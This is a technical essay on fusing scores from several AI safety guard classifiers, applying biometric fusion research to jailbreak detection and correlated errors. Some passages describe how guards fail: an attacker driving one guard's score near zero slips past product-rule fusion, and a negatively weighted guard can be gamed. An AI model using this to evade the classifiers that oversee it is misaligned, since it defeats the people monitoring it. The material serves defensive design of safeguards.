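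*Score normalization in multimodal biometric systems* (Jain, Nandakumar and Ross, 2005) compared normalization methods on face, fingerprint and hand-geometry scores from 100 users. Min–max, z-score and tanh, each followed by a simple sum, beat the other methods. Min–max and z-score were sensitive to outliers, so the paper recommended a robust method like tanh.

Normalization also assumes that future traffic will resemble the sample. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied models that write text by filling in masked words over several steps. One of their safety measures was a sum over the positions still masked, so it grew with response length. As responses lengthened from 64 to 512 tokens, its baseline on harmless prompts rose from 70 to 260 on one model and from 154 to 1,654 on another. A mean and standard deviation taken from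 short responses would make ordinary long ones look extreme. Dividing the sum by the number of masked positions kept the baseline within roughly a factor of two.

A change of language did more damage. Bach and colleagues ran a detector built for English on Chinese prompts, after resetting its thresholds on harmless Chinese traffic. It caught 6% of plainly worded harmful prompts, compared with 78% in English. Resetting a threshold can restore the false refusal rate but can't recover information missing from the scores. Rebuilding the affected signal from Chinese examples restored its ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

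### From independence to the product rule, and from there to the sum

Normalized scores have no fixed meaning. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, started instead from detectors that output probabilities, and derived the common rules from stated assumptions. In terms of guards, let P(h) be the share of inputs that are harmful, and let P(h | xᵢ) be the probability of harm given guard i's own measurements xᵢ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of harm given everything that n guards measured is proportional to

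P(h) × p(x₁, …, xₙ | h).

If the measurements are conditionally independent, the second factor splits into p(x₁ | h) × … × p(xₙ | h). Using Bayes' theorem again, each of these factors can be replaced by P(h | xᵢ) / P(h), leaving out terms that are the same for harmful and harmless inputs. This gives the product rule:

support for harm = P(h)^(1 − n) × P(h | x₁) × … × P(h | xₙ).

The system calculates the support for harmlessness in the same way and picks the larger of the two. The power of P(h) keeps the base rate from being counted more than once, since each guard's probability already includes it. For the prompt that both guards rated at 34%, the rule gives 11.3 for harm and 0.45 for harmlessness. The ratio is 25 to 1, or a 96% probability of harm, as before.

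The sum rule needs a further assumption, that no guard's measurements move the probability far from the base rate. Write P(h | xᵢ) = P(h)(1 + δᵢ), with every δᵢ much smaller than 1. The product rule becomes P(h)(1 + δ₁) … (1 + δₙ). Multiplying this out and dropping every term that contains two or more δs leaves P(h)(1 + δ₁ + … + δₙ), which is the same as

support for harm = (1 − n) P(h) + P(h | x₁) + … + P(h | xₙ).

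If harmful and harmless inputs are equally common, the first term is the same for both classes, so the rule amounts to averaging the guards' probabilities.

Kittler and colleagues concede that the extra assumption is unrealistic in most applications, and a guard whose probability always stayed near the base rate would be of little use. In the example, 34% is about 34 times the base rate, so δ is about 33. The sum rule still blocks the prompt, but with support of 0.66 against 0.34, far below 96%. A plain average that leaves out the base-rate term gives 34% and lets the prompt through.

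The minimum and maximum rules are cruder versions of the product and average rules, respectively. They can stand in for them because a product of probabilities is never larger than the smallest probability, and an average is never larger than the largest. The minimum of several harm scores reaches a threshold only if every score does, so the minimum rule is the all-flag rule with a shared threshold. The maximum rule needs only one score to reach that threshold, which makes it the any-flag rule.

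### How one near-zero value vetoes a product

In one of their two experiments, Kittler and colleagues had four programs read handwritten digits from US mail. They trained the programs on 18,468 images and tested them on 2,213. Each program alone read between 90.9% and 94.8% of the digits correctly. The right-hand column shows each rule's result for one image of a zero. Three programs gave probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00 that it was a zero, and the fourth gave 0.00.

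| Rule | Digits read correctly | Result for the image of a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 98.19% | 0.97 |
| Sum (as an average) | 98.05% | 0.74 |
| Majority vote | 97.96% | 3 votes of 4 |
| Maximum | 93.93% | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 86.00% | 0.00 |
| Product | 84.69% | 0.00 |

The product rule did worse than any of the four programs on its own, because a single zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the other programs output. This was partly due to the programs, one of which gave every digit a probability of zero whenever an image matched none of its stored patterns. Setting a minimum of, say, 0.001 for every output would have let the product rule read this image correctly by a wide margin.

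A biometric system that multiplies the probabilities that a user is genuine will reject the user if one match is very poor. When guards' probabilities of harm are multiplied, a single value close to zero admits the prompt instead, so an attacker may need to push only one guard's estimate that low. Suppose that harmful and harmless inputs are equally common and that three guards put the probability of harm at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.00001. The combined odds of harm are 99 × 99 × 0.00001, or about 0.1, so the product rule admits the prompt. The average probability is 0.66, which would block it.

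With only two guards, averaging offers no such protection. *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* (Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel, 2001) proves that the two rules are equivalent for two classes and two classifiers. With equal base rates, the product rule blocks when p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which simplifies to p₁ + p₂ > 1, the condition for blocking under the sum rule. Both rules therefore admit a prompt rated 0.99 by one guard and 0.001 by the other. The equivalence holds only when the system blocks at even odds. If it requires 99% certainty, two ratings of 0.95 are enough under the product rule, which combines them to 99.7%, but not under the sum rule, which averages them to 95%.

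### Why the sum tolerates bad estimates

The other experiment checked the identities of 37 people from a frontal view of the face, a profile and the voice. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. Used alone, the voice had a rate of 1.4%, the profile 8.5% and the frontal view 12.2%. The sum rule lowered the rate to 0.7%. The median gave 1.2%, the product 1.4%, the minimum 4.5% and the maximum 12.2%.

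The sum rule's lead over the product rule is uncertain because the test included only 37 genuine attempts, alongside 1,332 by impostors. Each wrongly rejected genuine attempt adds 2.7 percentage points to the false rejection rate, far more than the gap between the two rules.

Still, the rule with the least realistic assumptions had beaten the product rule twice. Kittler and colleagues looked for the reason in the errors of the estimates. Suppose guard i should report Pᵢ but reports Pᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is small compared with Pᵢ. The fused values are then approximately:

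- product: true product × [1 + e₁/P₁ + … + eₙ/Pₙ]
- sum: true sum × [1 + (e₁ + … + eₙ) / (P₁ + … + Pₙ)]

The product rule divides each error by its own Pᵢ, which is less than 1, so it magnifies the error, especially when Pᵢ is small. The sum rule divides the combined error by the sum of the probabilities, which is usually greater than 1 for the most likely class. If three guards should return 0.9, 0.9 and 0.02 but the third returns 0.005, the product falls by 75% and the sum by less than 1%.

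This argument is about fused values and doesn't directly measure how many decisions are wrong. Kittler and colleagues offer it as a plausible explanation, or at least a contributing factor. It also covers only small errors, whereas an adaptive attacker tries to cause a large one.

### Likelihood-ratio fusion

A likelihood ratio can be calculated from any kind of score, whether or not it resembles a probability. For n guards it is

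Λ(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁, …, sₙ | harmful) / p(s₁, …, sₙ | harmless),

and the system blocks when Λ reaches a threshold η. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that no rule with the same or a lower false refusal rate has a lower miss rate. To see why, treat the permitted false refusals as a budget. Blocking a particular combination of scores uses up some of the budget and catches some harmful inputs. The best way to spend it is to start with the combinations that catch the most harm per false refusal and to stop when the budget runs out. Harm caught per false refusal is exactly what Λ measures.

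The lemma assumes that both distributions are known. Estimating them jointly soon becomes impossible as guards are added. If a developer sorts each guard's scores into 20 bins, seven guards produce 1.28 billion combinations. If the guards' scores are independent within each class, Λ is the product of the guards' separate ratios, and 140 bins are enough for each class. The most important scores are also the rarest. At a false refusal rate of 0.1%, only 100 of 100,000 harmless prompts lie beyond the threshold, so the developer must estimate the harmless distribution there from those 100.

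*Robust Biometric Score Fusion by Naive Likelihood Ratio via Receiver Operating Characteristics* (Tao and Veldhuis, 2013) estimates the ratios from a limited number of points on each matcher's trade-off curve, rather than modelling the full distributions. This works because the slope of the curve is a likelihood ratio. Suppose a guard catches 70% of harmful inputs at a false refusal rate of 0.1% and 88% at a rate of 1%. Scores between those two thresholds occur in 18% of harmful inputs and 0.9% of harmless ones, so their likelihood ratio is 20. A developer could do this calculation from a vendor's published error rates, if the vendor's test prompts resembled the developer's traffic.

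Likelihood ratios can also account for how reliable a measurement is, so that a smudged fingerprint counts for less than a clear one. Karthik Nandakumar and colleagues included the quality of the biometric sample in a 2006 version of likelihood ratio fusion, and Damer and colleagues report that this helped considerably. The language of a prompt could play the same role for guards, since a low score means little from a guard that barely works in that language.

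### Trained combiners and the NIST comparison

A designer can also fit the rule to labelled examples. Logistic regression models the logarithm of the likelihood ratio directly, often as a weighted sum of the scores, using the weights that make the examples most probable. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest margin, which can be a curved boundary.

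The NIST study by Ulery and colleagues tested eight techniques on 15 pairs of face and fingerprint scores:

| Technique | What it needs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Product of likelihood ratios | Each matcher's score distribution for both classes | Consistently at the top |
| Logistic regression | Labelled scores from both classes | Consistently near the top |
| Best linear (weights chosen by trial at a fixed FAR) | Labelled scores from all matchers on the same comparisons | Consistently near the top |
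| Product of FARs | Impostor scores only | Consistently near the top |
| Maximum of FARs (any-flag) | Impostor scores only | Usually near the top |
| Sum of z-scores | A small sample of impostor scores | Inconsistent |
| Sum of raw scores | Nothing | Often poor, but good for two fingers on one matcher |
| Minimum of FARs (all-flag) | Impostor scores only | Consistently poor |

The successful techniques put most of their effort into modelling each matcher's scores separately, then fused the results with a sum or a product. The likelihood-ratio method needed special handling for the tails of the distributions and for spikes at particular values, and Ulery and colleagues warn that it requires advanced statistical skills. Logistic regression did almost as well with standard software.

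The product of likelihood ratios assumes that the matchers' scores are independent, but violating this assumption did not seem to affect accuracy much. Even two matchers analyzing the same fingerprint image, whose scores were highly dependent, did better together than alone. This is the closest biometric counterpart to two guards that read the same prompt, although nobody in the study was trying to deceive the matchers.

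The product of FARs is interesting for guards because it needs data from only one class. It replaces each score with the share of impostors who would score at least as high, and multiplies the shares. Guard developers have plenty of harmless traffic and few examples of future attacks, so they would use harmless inputs in place of impostors. If 1% of harmless inputs score at least as high as a given prompt on each of two guards, the product is 0.0001. If the guards are independent, about 1 harmless input in 1,000 would have a product that low. Ulery and colleagues note that the method lacks a solid theoretical basis. It can't use what is known about attacks, but outdated attack examples can't skew it.

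Ulery and colleagues summarize two earlier studies of support vector machines, which NIST did not test. In one, with 295 people, a support vector machine and a Bayesian classifier performed almost equally well on face and voice scores, and both beat a linear discriminant, a decision tree and a neural network. In the other, with about 100 people, a support vector machine beat the sum of normalized scores. Ulery and colleagues consider many such data sets too small to measure performance at low false acceptance rates. They also point out that studies comparing techniques are really comparing implementations of them. According to Damer and colleagues, some studies have found that simple rules perform as well as trained classifiers or better.

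### What happens when guards' scores are combined

Bach and colleagues compared four ways of combining three safety signals. All three came from the probabilities that a single diffusion model calculates as it writes, so they are less varied than three separate guards would be. The any-flag rule gave each signal its own threshold. A second method took the largest of the three z-scores and a third added them up, each with one threshold for the result. The last was logistic regression. The target was a false refusal rate of at most 10%. The table shows the share of attacks detected, for the cases in which the any-flag rule was weakest and one in which it was strong:

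| Model and attack | Any-flag | Largest z-score | Sum of z-scores | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, attack 1 | 28.7% | 29.5% | 28.7% | 56.5% |
| LLaDA-8B, attack 2 | 21.4% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 53.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5, attack 2 | 9.8% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 29.8% |
| Dream-7B, attack 1 | 91.2% | 91.2% | 84.1% | 78.0% |

Taking the largest z-score is essentially the any-flag rule with better thresholds. To refuse at most 10% of harmless prompts overall, the any-flag rule let each signal flag at most 3.3%. The signals sometimes flagged the same prompts, so the rule refused only 8.7–9.3% of harmless prompts. The other methods refused the full 10%, which may account for the small gain from the largest z-score.

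Adding the z-scores did worse where one signal was much more informative than the other two, which diluted it. Logistic regression roughly doubled detection or did better than that on the LLaDA models. Under attack 2, two of the signals tend to move in the wrong direction, and a fitted rule can give them a negative weight. But a signal that moves in the wrong direction under one attack may be the best evidence of another. Logistic regression detected fewer attacks on Dream-7B. On LLaDA-8B, with false refusals limited to 5%, it caught 69.0% of plainly worded harmful prompts, while the any-flag rule caught 75.3%.

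The test favoured the fitted rule because ordinary cross-validation holds back some prompts for testing but not a whole kind of attack, so the rule had already learned from similar cases. The false refusal rate was also about 100 times what a large chatbot service would accept, and 450 harmless prompts are too few to measure a rate of 0.1%.

Cunningham and colleagues worked at that lower rate, testing combinations of Anthropic's classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to obtain dangerous information. None of these testers' exchanges had been used in training. The probe alone missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted average of the two did substantially better than either one. Averaging the Haiku classifier with a smaller external classifier brought only a modest gain, probably because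 the external classifier's scores were more correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the probe's were. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same exchanges they used for testing, which makes the combinations look better than they are. For the probe and the Haiku classifier, this effect was probably small, because equal weights did nearly as well.

Anthropic averages the guards' log-odds rather than their probabilities. A guard's log-odds are the logarithm of the prior odds plus the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so adding the guards' log-odds multiplies their likelihood ratios. The method is therefore a weighted version of Kittler's product rule. Poh (2006), in a doctoral thesis on biometric fusion, recommends this scale, arguing that log-likelihood ratios are much more useful in practice than probabilities, although the two are equivalent in theory. Averaging instead of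 summing makes no difference, because Anthropic sets the threshold by the share of ordinary conversations refused, and halving every total would also halve that threshold.

The combined system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, slightly more than the 0.036% flagged by an earlier two-stage system that had no probe and cost about eight times as much to run. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in the earlier system in 569,000 attempts, and one in the combined system in 198,000. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 1.7 on average, so this result is weak evidence of an improvement. The two systems also protected different models and used different first stages. The better evidence that averaging helps comes from the 7,000 recorded exchanges, but they are a fixed collection and can't show how an attacker would adapt to the average.

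### Whether guard scores are calibrated well enough

A probability is calibrated if 70% of the inputs rated at 70% are harmful. A single guard doesn't need calibrated scores, since its operator can move the threshold. For example, *GuardNet* (2026) combines three small neural networks to detect jailbreaks. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased its F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, from about 0.77 to about 0.92. The fused scores ranked prompts well but were shifted.

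Moving the final threshold doesn't help when guards differ in their miscalibration. Suppose that harmful and harmless inputs are equally common, and that one guard correctly outputs a 95% probability of harm. The other should output 10% but is overconfident and outputs 0.1%. The product rule then gives a 2% chance of harm, instead of the 68% it would give with the correct value.

Guards make errors of this kind. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured the gap between guards' confidence and their accuracy. Even the better guards had an average gap of more than 10 percentage points, and the gap varied widely between data sets. Most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence between 90% and 100%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found the same overconfidence in Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

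The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a guard's log-odds by a constant T fitted on labelled examples. In a sum of log-odds, this is the same as changing the guard's weight. In *Guarding the Meaning*, temperature scaling narrowed the gap, as did training guards to score paraphrases consistently. *UniGuard* (2026) also corrects a guard's built-in bias by measuring its output on an empty input and adjusting later predictions to cancel that bias.

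A temperature fitted on one set of data may not suit another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) reports a test of temperatures fitted for chest X-ray classifiers on one collection of images and applied to another. Calibration did not consistently improve, and the classifiers became more confident in their wrong answers. Anthropic's refusal rates show a similar problem with thresholds. The older pair of guards and the exchange classifier both refused 0.1% on WildChat, but on production traffic the pair refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%.

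The sum and product rules therefore need guards that are calibrated on the traffic they will classify, and published guards are not calibrated that well. Likelihood ratios and trained weights can correct a guard's scale, but only if scores keep the distributions they had in the sample used to fit them. As with error rates, harmless traffic can roughly meet this condition, but harmful traffic does not, because an adaptive attacker looks for prompts that score like harmless ones.

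## Correlated errors and how much they reduce the value of another detector

Under the any-flag rule, a second guard can only help with harmful inputs that the first one misses. If the two err independently and the second misses 10% of harmful inputs, it catches 90% of what gets past the first. If both miss the same harmful inputs, the second catches nothing more. Most pairs of guards fall between these two cases, and a correlation coefficient for their errors can express where.

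### The joint miss rate of two guards

Let M₁ be 1 when guard 1 misses a harmful input and 0 when it flags it, and define M₂ in the same way for guard 2. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both guards miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of M₁ and M₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or P(both miss) − m₁m₂. A quantity that is 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise has a variance of m(1 − m). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the two variances multiplied together gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives

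P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ √[ m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) ].

The same formula, with false refusal rates in place of miss rates, gives the share of harmless inputs that both guards refuse. The any-flag rule's false refusal rate is f₁ + f₂ minus that share.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 for both kinds of error in the two guards that each miss 10% of harmful inputs and refuse 2% of harmless ones. The joint miss rate is then 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, instead of 1%. Both guards refuse 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.0196 = 1.02% of harmless inputs, so the any-flag rule refuses 2.98% instead of 3.96%. The pair is still slightly better than one guard with a lower threshold, which would miss about 7.3% of harmful inputs at the same refusal rate, on the earlier bell-curve assumption.

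Correlation matters most when the guards are good. If each guard misses only 1% of harmful inputs, two independent guards will both miss 0.01% of them. A correlation of only 0.1 between their misses raises this to 0.11%, eleven times as much. Such a correlation is also hard to detect. In a test with 1,000 harmful prompts, independent guards would both miss 0.1 prompts on average, and the correlated guards 1.1. Even the correlated guards would have no joint misses in about a third of such tests.

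The coefficient can also mislead when the guards differ in quality. Guards A and C from the weighted-vote example miss 5% and 30% of harmful inputs. Their joint miss rate can't exceed 5%, and it reaches 5% when ρ is 0.35. At that value C misses everything A misses, so adding C under the any-flag rule catches no more harmful inputs, although 0.35 looks like a moderate correlation. Developers who report ρ should therefore report the joint miss rate too.

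### Separate correlations for harmful and harmless inputs

The two kinds of error can have different correlations. Two guards might refuse the same harmless chemistry questions because both respond to the same words, and yet miss quite different harmful prompts. For the same pair of guards, the possibilities look like this:

| ρ on harmful inputs | ρ on harmless inputs | Any-flag: misses | Any-flag: false refusals | All-flag: misses | All-flag: false refusals |
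|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 3.96% | 19% | 0.04% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% | 2.98% | 19% | 1.02% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.5% | 3.96% | 14.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.98% | 14.5% | 1.02% |

The second row is the best case for the any-flag rule. Each guard catches harmful inputs that the other misses, and both refuse many of the same harmless ones, so the second guard adds fewer false refusals. The third row is the best case for the all-flag rule, which catches a harmful input only if both guards flag it and admits a harmless one if either guard admits it.

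Mixing harmful and harmless inputs hides this. Suppose that half the traffic is harmful and that the guards' errors are independent within each kind of input. The correlation between their verdicts across all the traffic is still 0.78, because both guards usually flag harmful inputs and allow harmless ones. Correlating their errors instead of their verdicts avoids that problem, but when harmful requests are rare, the result depends almost entirely on false refusals. If 0.1% of a million requests are harmful, each guard makes about 100 misses and 20,000 false refusals.

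### Why pairs are not enough

With three or more guards, the pairwise correlations no longer determine the joint miss rate. Imagine seven guards that each miss 10% of harmful inputs, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. This could come about in at least two ways:

- Shared blind spot: 5.26% of harmful inputs get past every guard, and each guard independently misses 5% of the rest.
- Graded difficulty: each harmful input has its own chance of getting past a guard, which is the same for every guard, and the guards err independently given that chance. The chances follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9, so most inputs are easy to catch, some are very hard and the others lie in between.

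| Guards under the any-flag rule | Independent | Graded difficulty | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 1.8% | 5.3% |

Testing guards in pairs cannot distinguish the last two columns, even though five extra guards cut misses by two thirds in one and do almost nothing in the other. Difficulty is a real source of overlap between safeguards' failures. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found that 71% of the association between these failures came from how hard each harmful behaviour was to elicit from the undefended model.

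### Fusing correlated verdicts

The Chair–Varshney rule multiplies likelihood ratios, so it overstates the evidence when guards tend to agree. In the two-guard example, one flag has a likelihood ratio of 45, and the rule gives two flags a ratio of 45 × 45 = 2,025. With a correlation of 0.5 on both kinds of input, both guards flag 85.5% of harmful inputs and 1.02% of harmless ones, so the true ratio is 84, less than twice the ratio for one flag. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the rule gives a 95% chance of harm after two flags, but the true chance is 46%.

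*Optimum multisensor fusion of correlated local decisions* (Drakopoulos and Lee, 1991) derived the rule for combining correlated detectors' decisions that gives the fewest misses at a given false alarm rate. It assumed that each detector's own decision rule is fixed, and it described the correlation with a finite set of conditional probabilities. In a simpler case, where one number sets the whole correlation structure, both the system's performance and the advantage of having more detectors fell as that number rose.

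A year later, Kam, Zhu and Gray published *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, which writes the joint probability of the verdicts as a correction to the independent case. Let uᵢ be 1 if guard i flags and 0 if it admits, let pᵢ be its chance of flagging an input of the kind in question, and let zᵢ = (uᵢ − pᵢ) / √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]. The Bahadur–Lazarsfeld expansion is

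P(all verdicts) = (product of the separate probabilities) × [1 + Σ ρᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ + Σ ρᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖ + …].

The first sum covers every pair of guards, the next every group of three, and so on. For two guards that each miss 10%, a miss gives z = −3, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 × (1 + 0.5 × 9) = 5.5%, as before. The terms for larger groups distinguish the shared blind spot from graded difficulty. They also make the rule hard to use, because with seven guards a developer would have to estimate 120 coefficients for harmful inputs and another 120 for harmless ones.

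Correlation can also change the form of the best rule. In *The good, bad, and ugly*, Willett, Swaszek and Blum (2000) studied the case they considered the simplest meaningful one. Two sensors with correlated Gaussian noise each send one bit, and a signal shifts the mean of each reading. For some combinations of signal strength and correlation, the best design gives each sensor a single threshold, as with independent sensors. For others, it ignores one sensor or gives a sensor two thresholds. Sometimes the best fusion rule is XOR, which raises an alarm only when exactly one sensor does.

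An example with full scores shows how correlation can make a second guard useless. Suppose that both guards' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that harmful inputs raise guard 1's average score by 2 and guard 2's by 1. The best weighted sum then gives the guards weights proportional to 2 − ρ and 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their scores. At a correlation of 0.5, guard 2's weight is zero. Above that, the weight is negative, and guard 2 becomes useful again because subtracting its score removes some of the noise that both scores share. The distance between the average combined scores for harmful and harmless inputs, in standard deviations, is 2.24 at a correlation of 0, 2.00 at 0.5 and 2.71 at 0.9. Very strong correlation can therefore help when the guards are unequal. The benefit would be fragile in an adversarial setting, because anything that raises guard 2's score when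 its weight is negative makes a prompt look more harmless.

XOR, which blocks a prompt when exactly one of two guards flags it, can be the best rule for a similar reason. Suppose that unusual formatting makes both guards flag 10% of harmless prompts, while exactly one flags another 2%. Among harmful prompts, both flag 15% and exactly one flags 60%. Two flags then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, compared with 30 for a disagreement. If blocking requires a ratio of at least 10, the system should block when the guards disagree and admit when both flag. Willett and colleagues call the decision rules that XOR implies "bizarre", and an operator would have trouble defending one to users. But the example shows why a developer can't assume that more flags mean more danger.

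### Copulas and the data they need

A developer usually knows how each guard's scores behave separately and much less about how they behave together. Copulas keep these two things apart. First, replace each score with its percentile among scores from the same guard, so that every guard's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A copula is a joint distribution of such percentiles. Sklar's theorem states that any joint distribution of continuous scores can be written as

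F(s₁, …, sₙ) = C( F₁(s₁), …, Fₙ(sₙ) ),

where each Fᵢ describes one guard and C, the copula, contains all the dependence between them. Sundaresan, Varshney and Rao, in *Copula-based fusion of correlated decisions*, used this to derive the optimal fusion rule for correlated verdicts when only the separate distributions are known in advance. They illustrated it with the detection of nuclear radiation.

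The choice of copula, the function that describes how the guards' scores depend on each other, matters because misses happen at the low end of the score range. If two guards' scores on harmful inputs have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and each guard misses the lowest-scoring 10%, both guards miss the same 3.2% of harmful inputs. The correlation between their misses is 0.25. Another copula with the same overall correlation can tie the lowest scores together more closely, which would raise the joint miss rate. Joint misses therefore need to be counted directly, because the correlation between scores isn't enough to determine how often they occur.

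Most standard copulas have too few parameters to describe several detectors well. *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (Zhang, Theagarajan and colleagues, 2018) builds the joint distribution from two-variable copulas arranged in a series of trees. For three sensors, its fusion rule sums seven weighted terms: one for each verdict, one for the product of each pair of verdicts and one for the product of all three. The last four disappear if the sensors are independent, which leaves the Chair–Varshney rule. In the two-guard example, the product of the two verdicts has a weight of −1.49 in natural logarithms, which corrects for counting the same evidence twice.

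In simulations with three sensors, the copula rule clearly outperformed the Chair–Varshney rule, which assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. When the sensors' noise was strongly correlated, the Chair–Varshney rule did worse than random guessing, and the copula rule did only slightly better than guessing. A rule that wrongly assumes independence can therefore be worse than having no detector. However, the simulated system pooled 100 rounds of verdicts before deciding, which gives a systematic mistake many chances to accumulate, while a guard system usually gets one round per prompt.

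The method requires enough raw scores from all the sensors, collected in advance. It also assumes that the sensors' joint behaviour doesn't change afterwards. The number of possible tree structures grows quickly, from 3 for three detectors to about 2.6 million for seven, so Zhang and colleagues choose the trees one at a time, starting with the most strongly dependent pairs. For guards, the fit on harmful inputs would depend most on the few prompts that several guards miss or nearly miss.

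### Several algorithms on one trait, or several traits

Biometric researchers can choose how much correlation they get, because a system can combine several traits or several algorithms that analyze the same one. Poh and Bengio (2005), in *How Do Correlation and Variance of Base-Experts Affect Fusion in Biometric Authentication*, modelled each matcher's score as a fixed value for genuine users or impostors plus noise, for example from poor lighting. If N matchers have the same noise variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of their scores has variance

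σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

Averaging the scores of N matchers divides the variance by N if their noise is uncorrelated, but doesn't reduce it if the noise is perfectly correlated. Poh and Bengio calculate the variance separately for genuine users and impostors, then convert it into an equal error rate. For two matchers that each have a rate of 10%, their formula gives 3.5% after averaging if the noise is uncorrelated, 6.9% at a correlation of 0.5 and 9.4% at 0.9. Negative correlation lowers the rate further, to 0.5% at −0.5.

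The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed. In 1,186 experiments on face and voice data, only about a quarter of the score distributions passed a test of normality, but the predicted error rates still had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured ones.

Poh and Bengio ran 70 fusion experiments, testing every pairing of three face systems and two voice systems under seven conditions. Positive correlation reduced the benefit of fusion, which favours pairing a face system with a voice system, since two face systems receive the same badly lit image. But Poh and Bengio warn against looking at correlation alone. Suppose a system has an equal error rate of 5%. Averaging its scores with those of an equally good system at a correlation of 0.5 lowers the rate to 2.9%. Averaging them with those of an uncorrelated system whose own rate is 25% leaves the rate at about 5%, because a plain average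 gives the weaker system too much weight.

Correlated algorithms can still be worth combining, as NIST found with two matchers on one fingerprint. Poh and Bengio describe an earlier study in which averaging more algorithms for the same trait kept improving results, even though their scores were highly correlated. Another study found that adding samples of one trait can stop helping after a point. These single-trait results are the relevant ones for prompt guards, which all process the same text.

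### Effective votes

The variance formula also gives a simple measure of what a panel is worth. An average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance of k correlated votes, and writing φ for the average correlation between them, gives

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

As the number of panel members k grows, the number of independent votes the panel is worth approaches 1/φ, where φ is the average correlation between the members' errors. At an average correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is worth at most two independent votes.

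In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is a language inference task rather than a safety task. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The first five models alone were worth 1.96, and adding any number of similar models would not raise the total above about 2.6.

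A majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had erred independently, the vote would have been correct on about 94%. On two other inference data sets, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Choosing the best model after scoring all of them on the same items favors that model, but probably not by enough to explain the 6.5-point gap.

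All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The correlation also varied with the type of item. The panel was equivalent to 1.85 independent votes when the correct answer was "contradiction" and 2.40 when it was "neutral". This is another reason to measure guards separately on harmful and harmless inputs.

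Kohli tried several ways of recovering the lost accuracy. Weighting the models by their individual accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard method that estimates each model's error rates without correct labels lowered it to 70.7%. Across four data sets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and one with independent errors. Weights based on the correlations closed about 21% on one data set and made results worse on another.

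Using models from different families didn't help much. Models from the same family had an average error correlation only 0.047 higher than models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering increased the correlation. Ten human annotators were worth roughly 4 to 6 effective votes, though that estimate treats them as interchangeable.

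Effective votes describe the spread of an average, so they predict joint misses only roughly. Seven guards with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.75 effective votes. If each guard misses 10% of harmful inputs, 1.75 independent guards would have a joint miss rate of 0.1^1.75 = 1.8%. That matches the graded-difficulty case above but is only a third of the 5.3% in the shared-blind-spot case. A developer who wants to know how often all the guards miss the same input has to count those misses directly.

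### Shared errors across language models

Larger samples of models show the same tendency as Kohli's small panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for those similarities. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

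This measure doesn't translate directly to guards. A guard has only one wrong answer for each input, so two guards that are both wrong always agree. For guards, the important quantity is how often both are wrong, which Kim and colleagues deliberately didn't measure because they looked only at joint errors. Their results make shared weaknesses plausible in guards built on large language models, but can't be used to estimate ρ.

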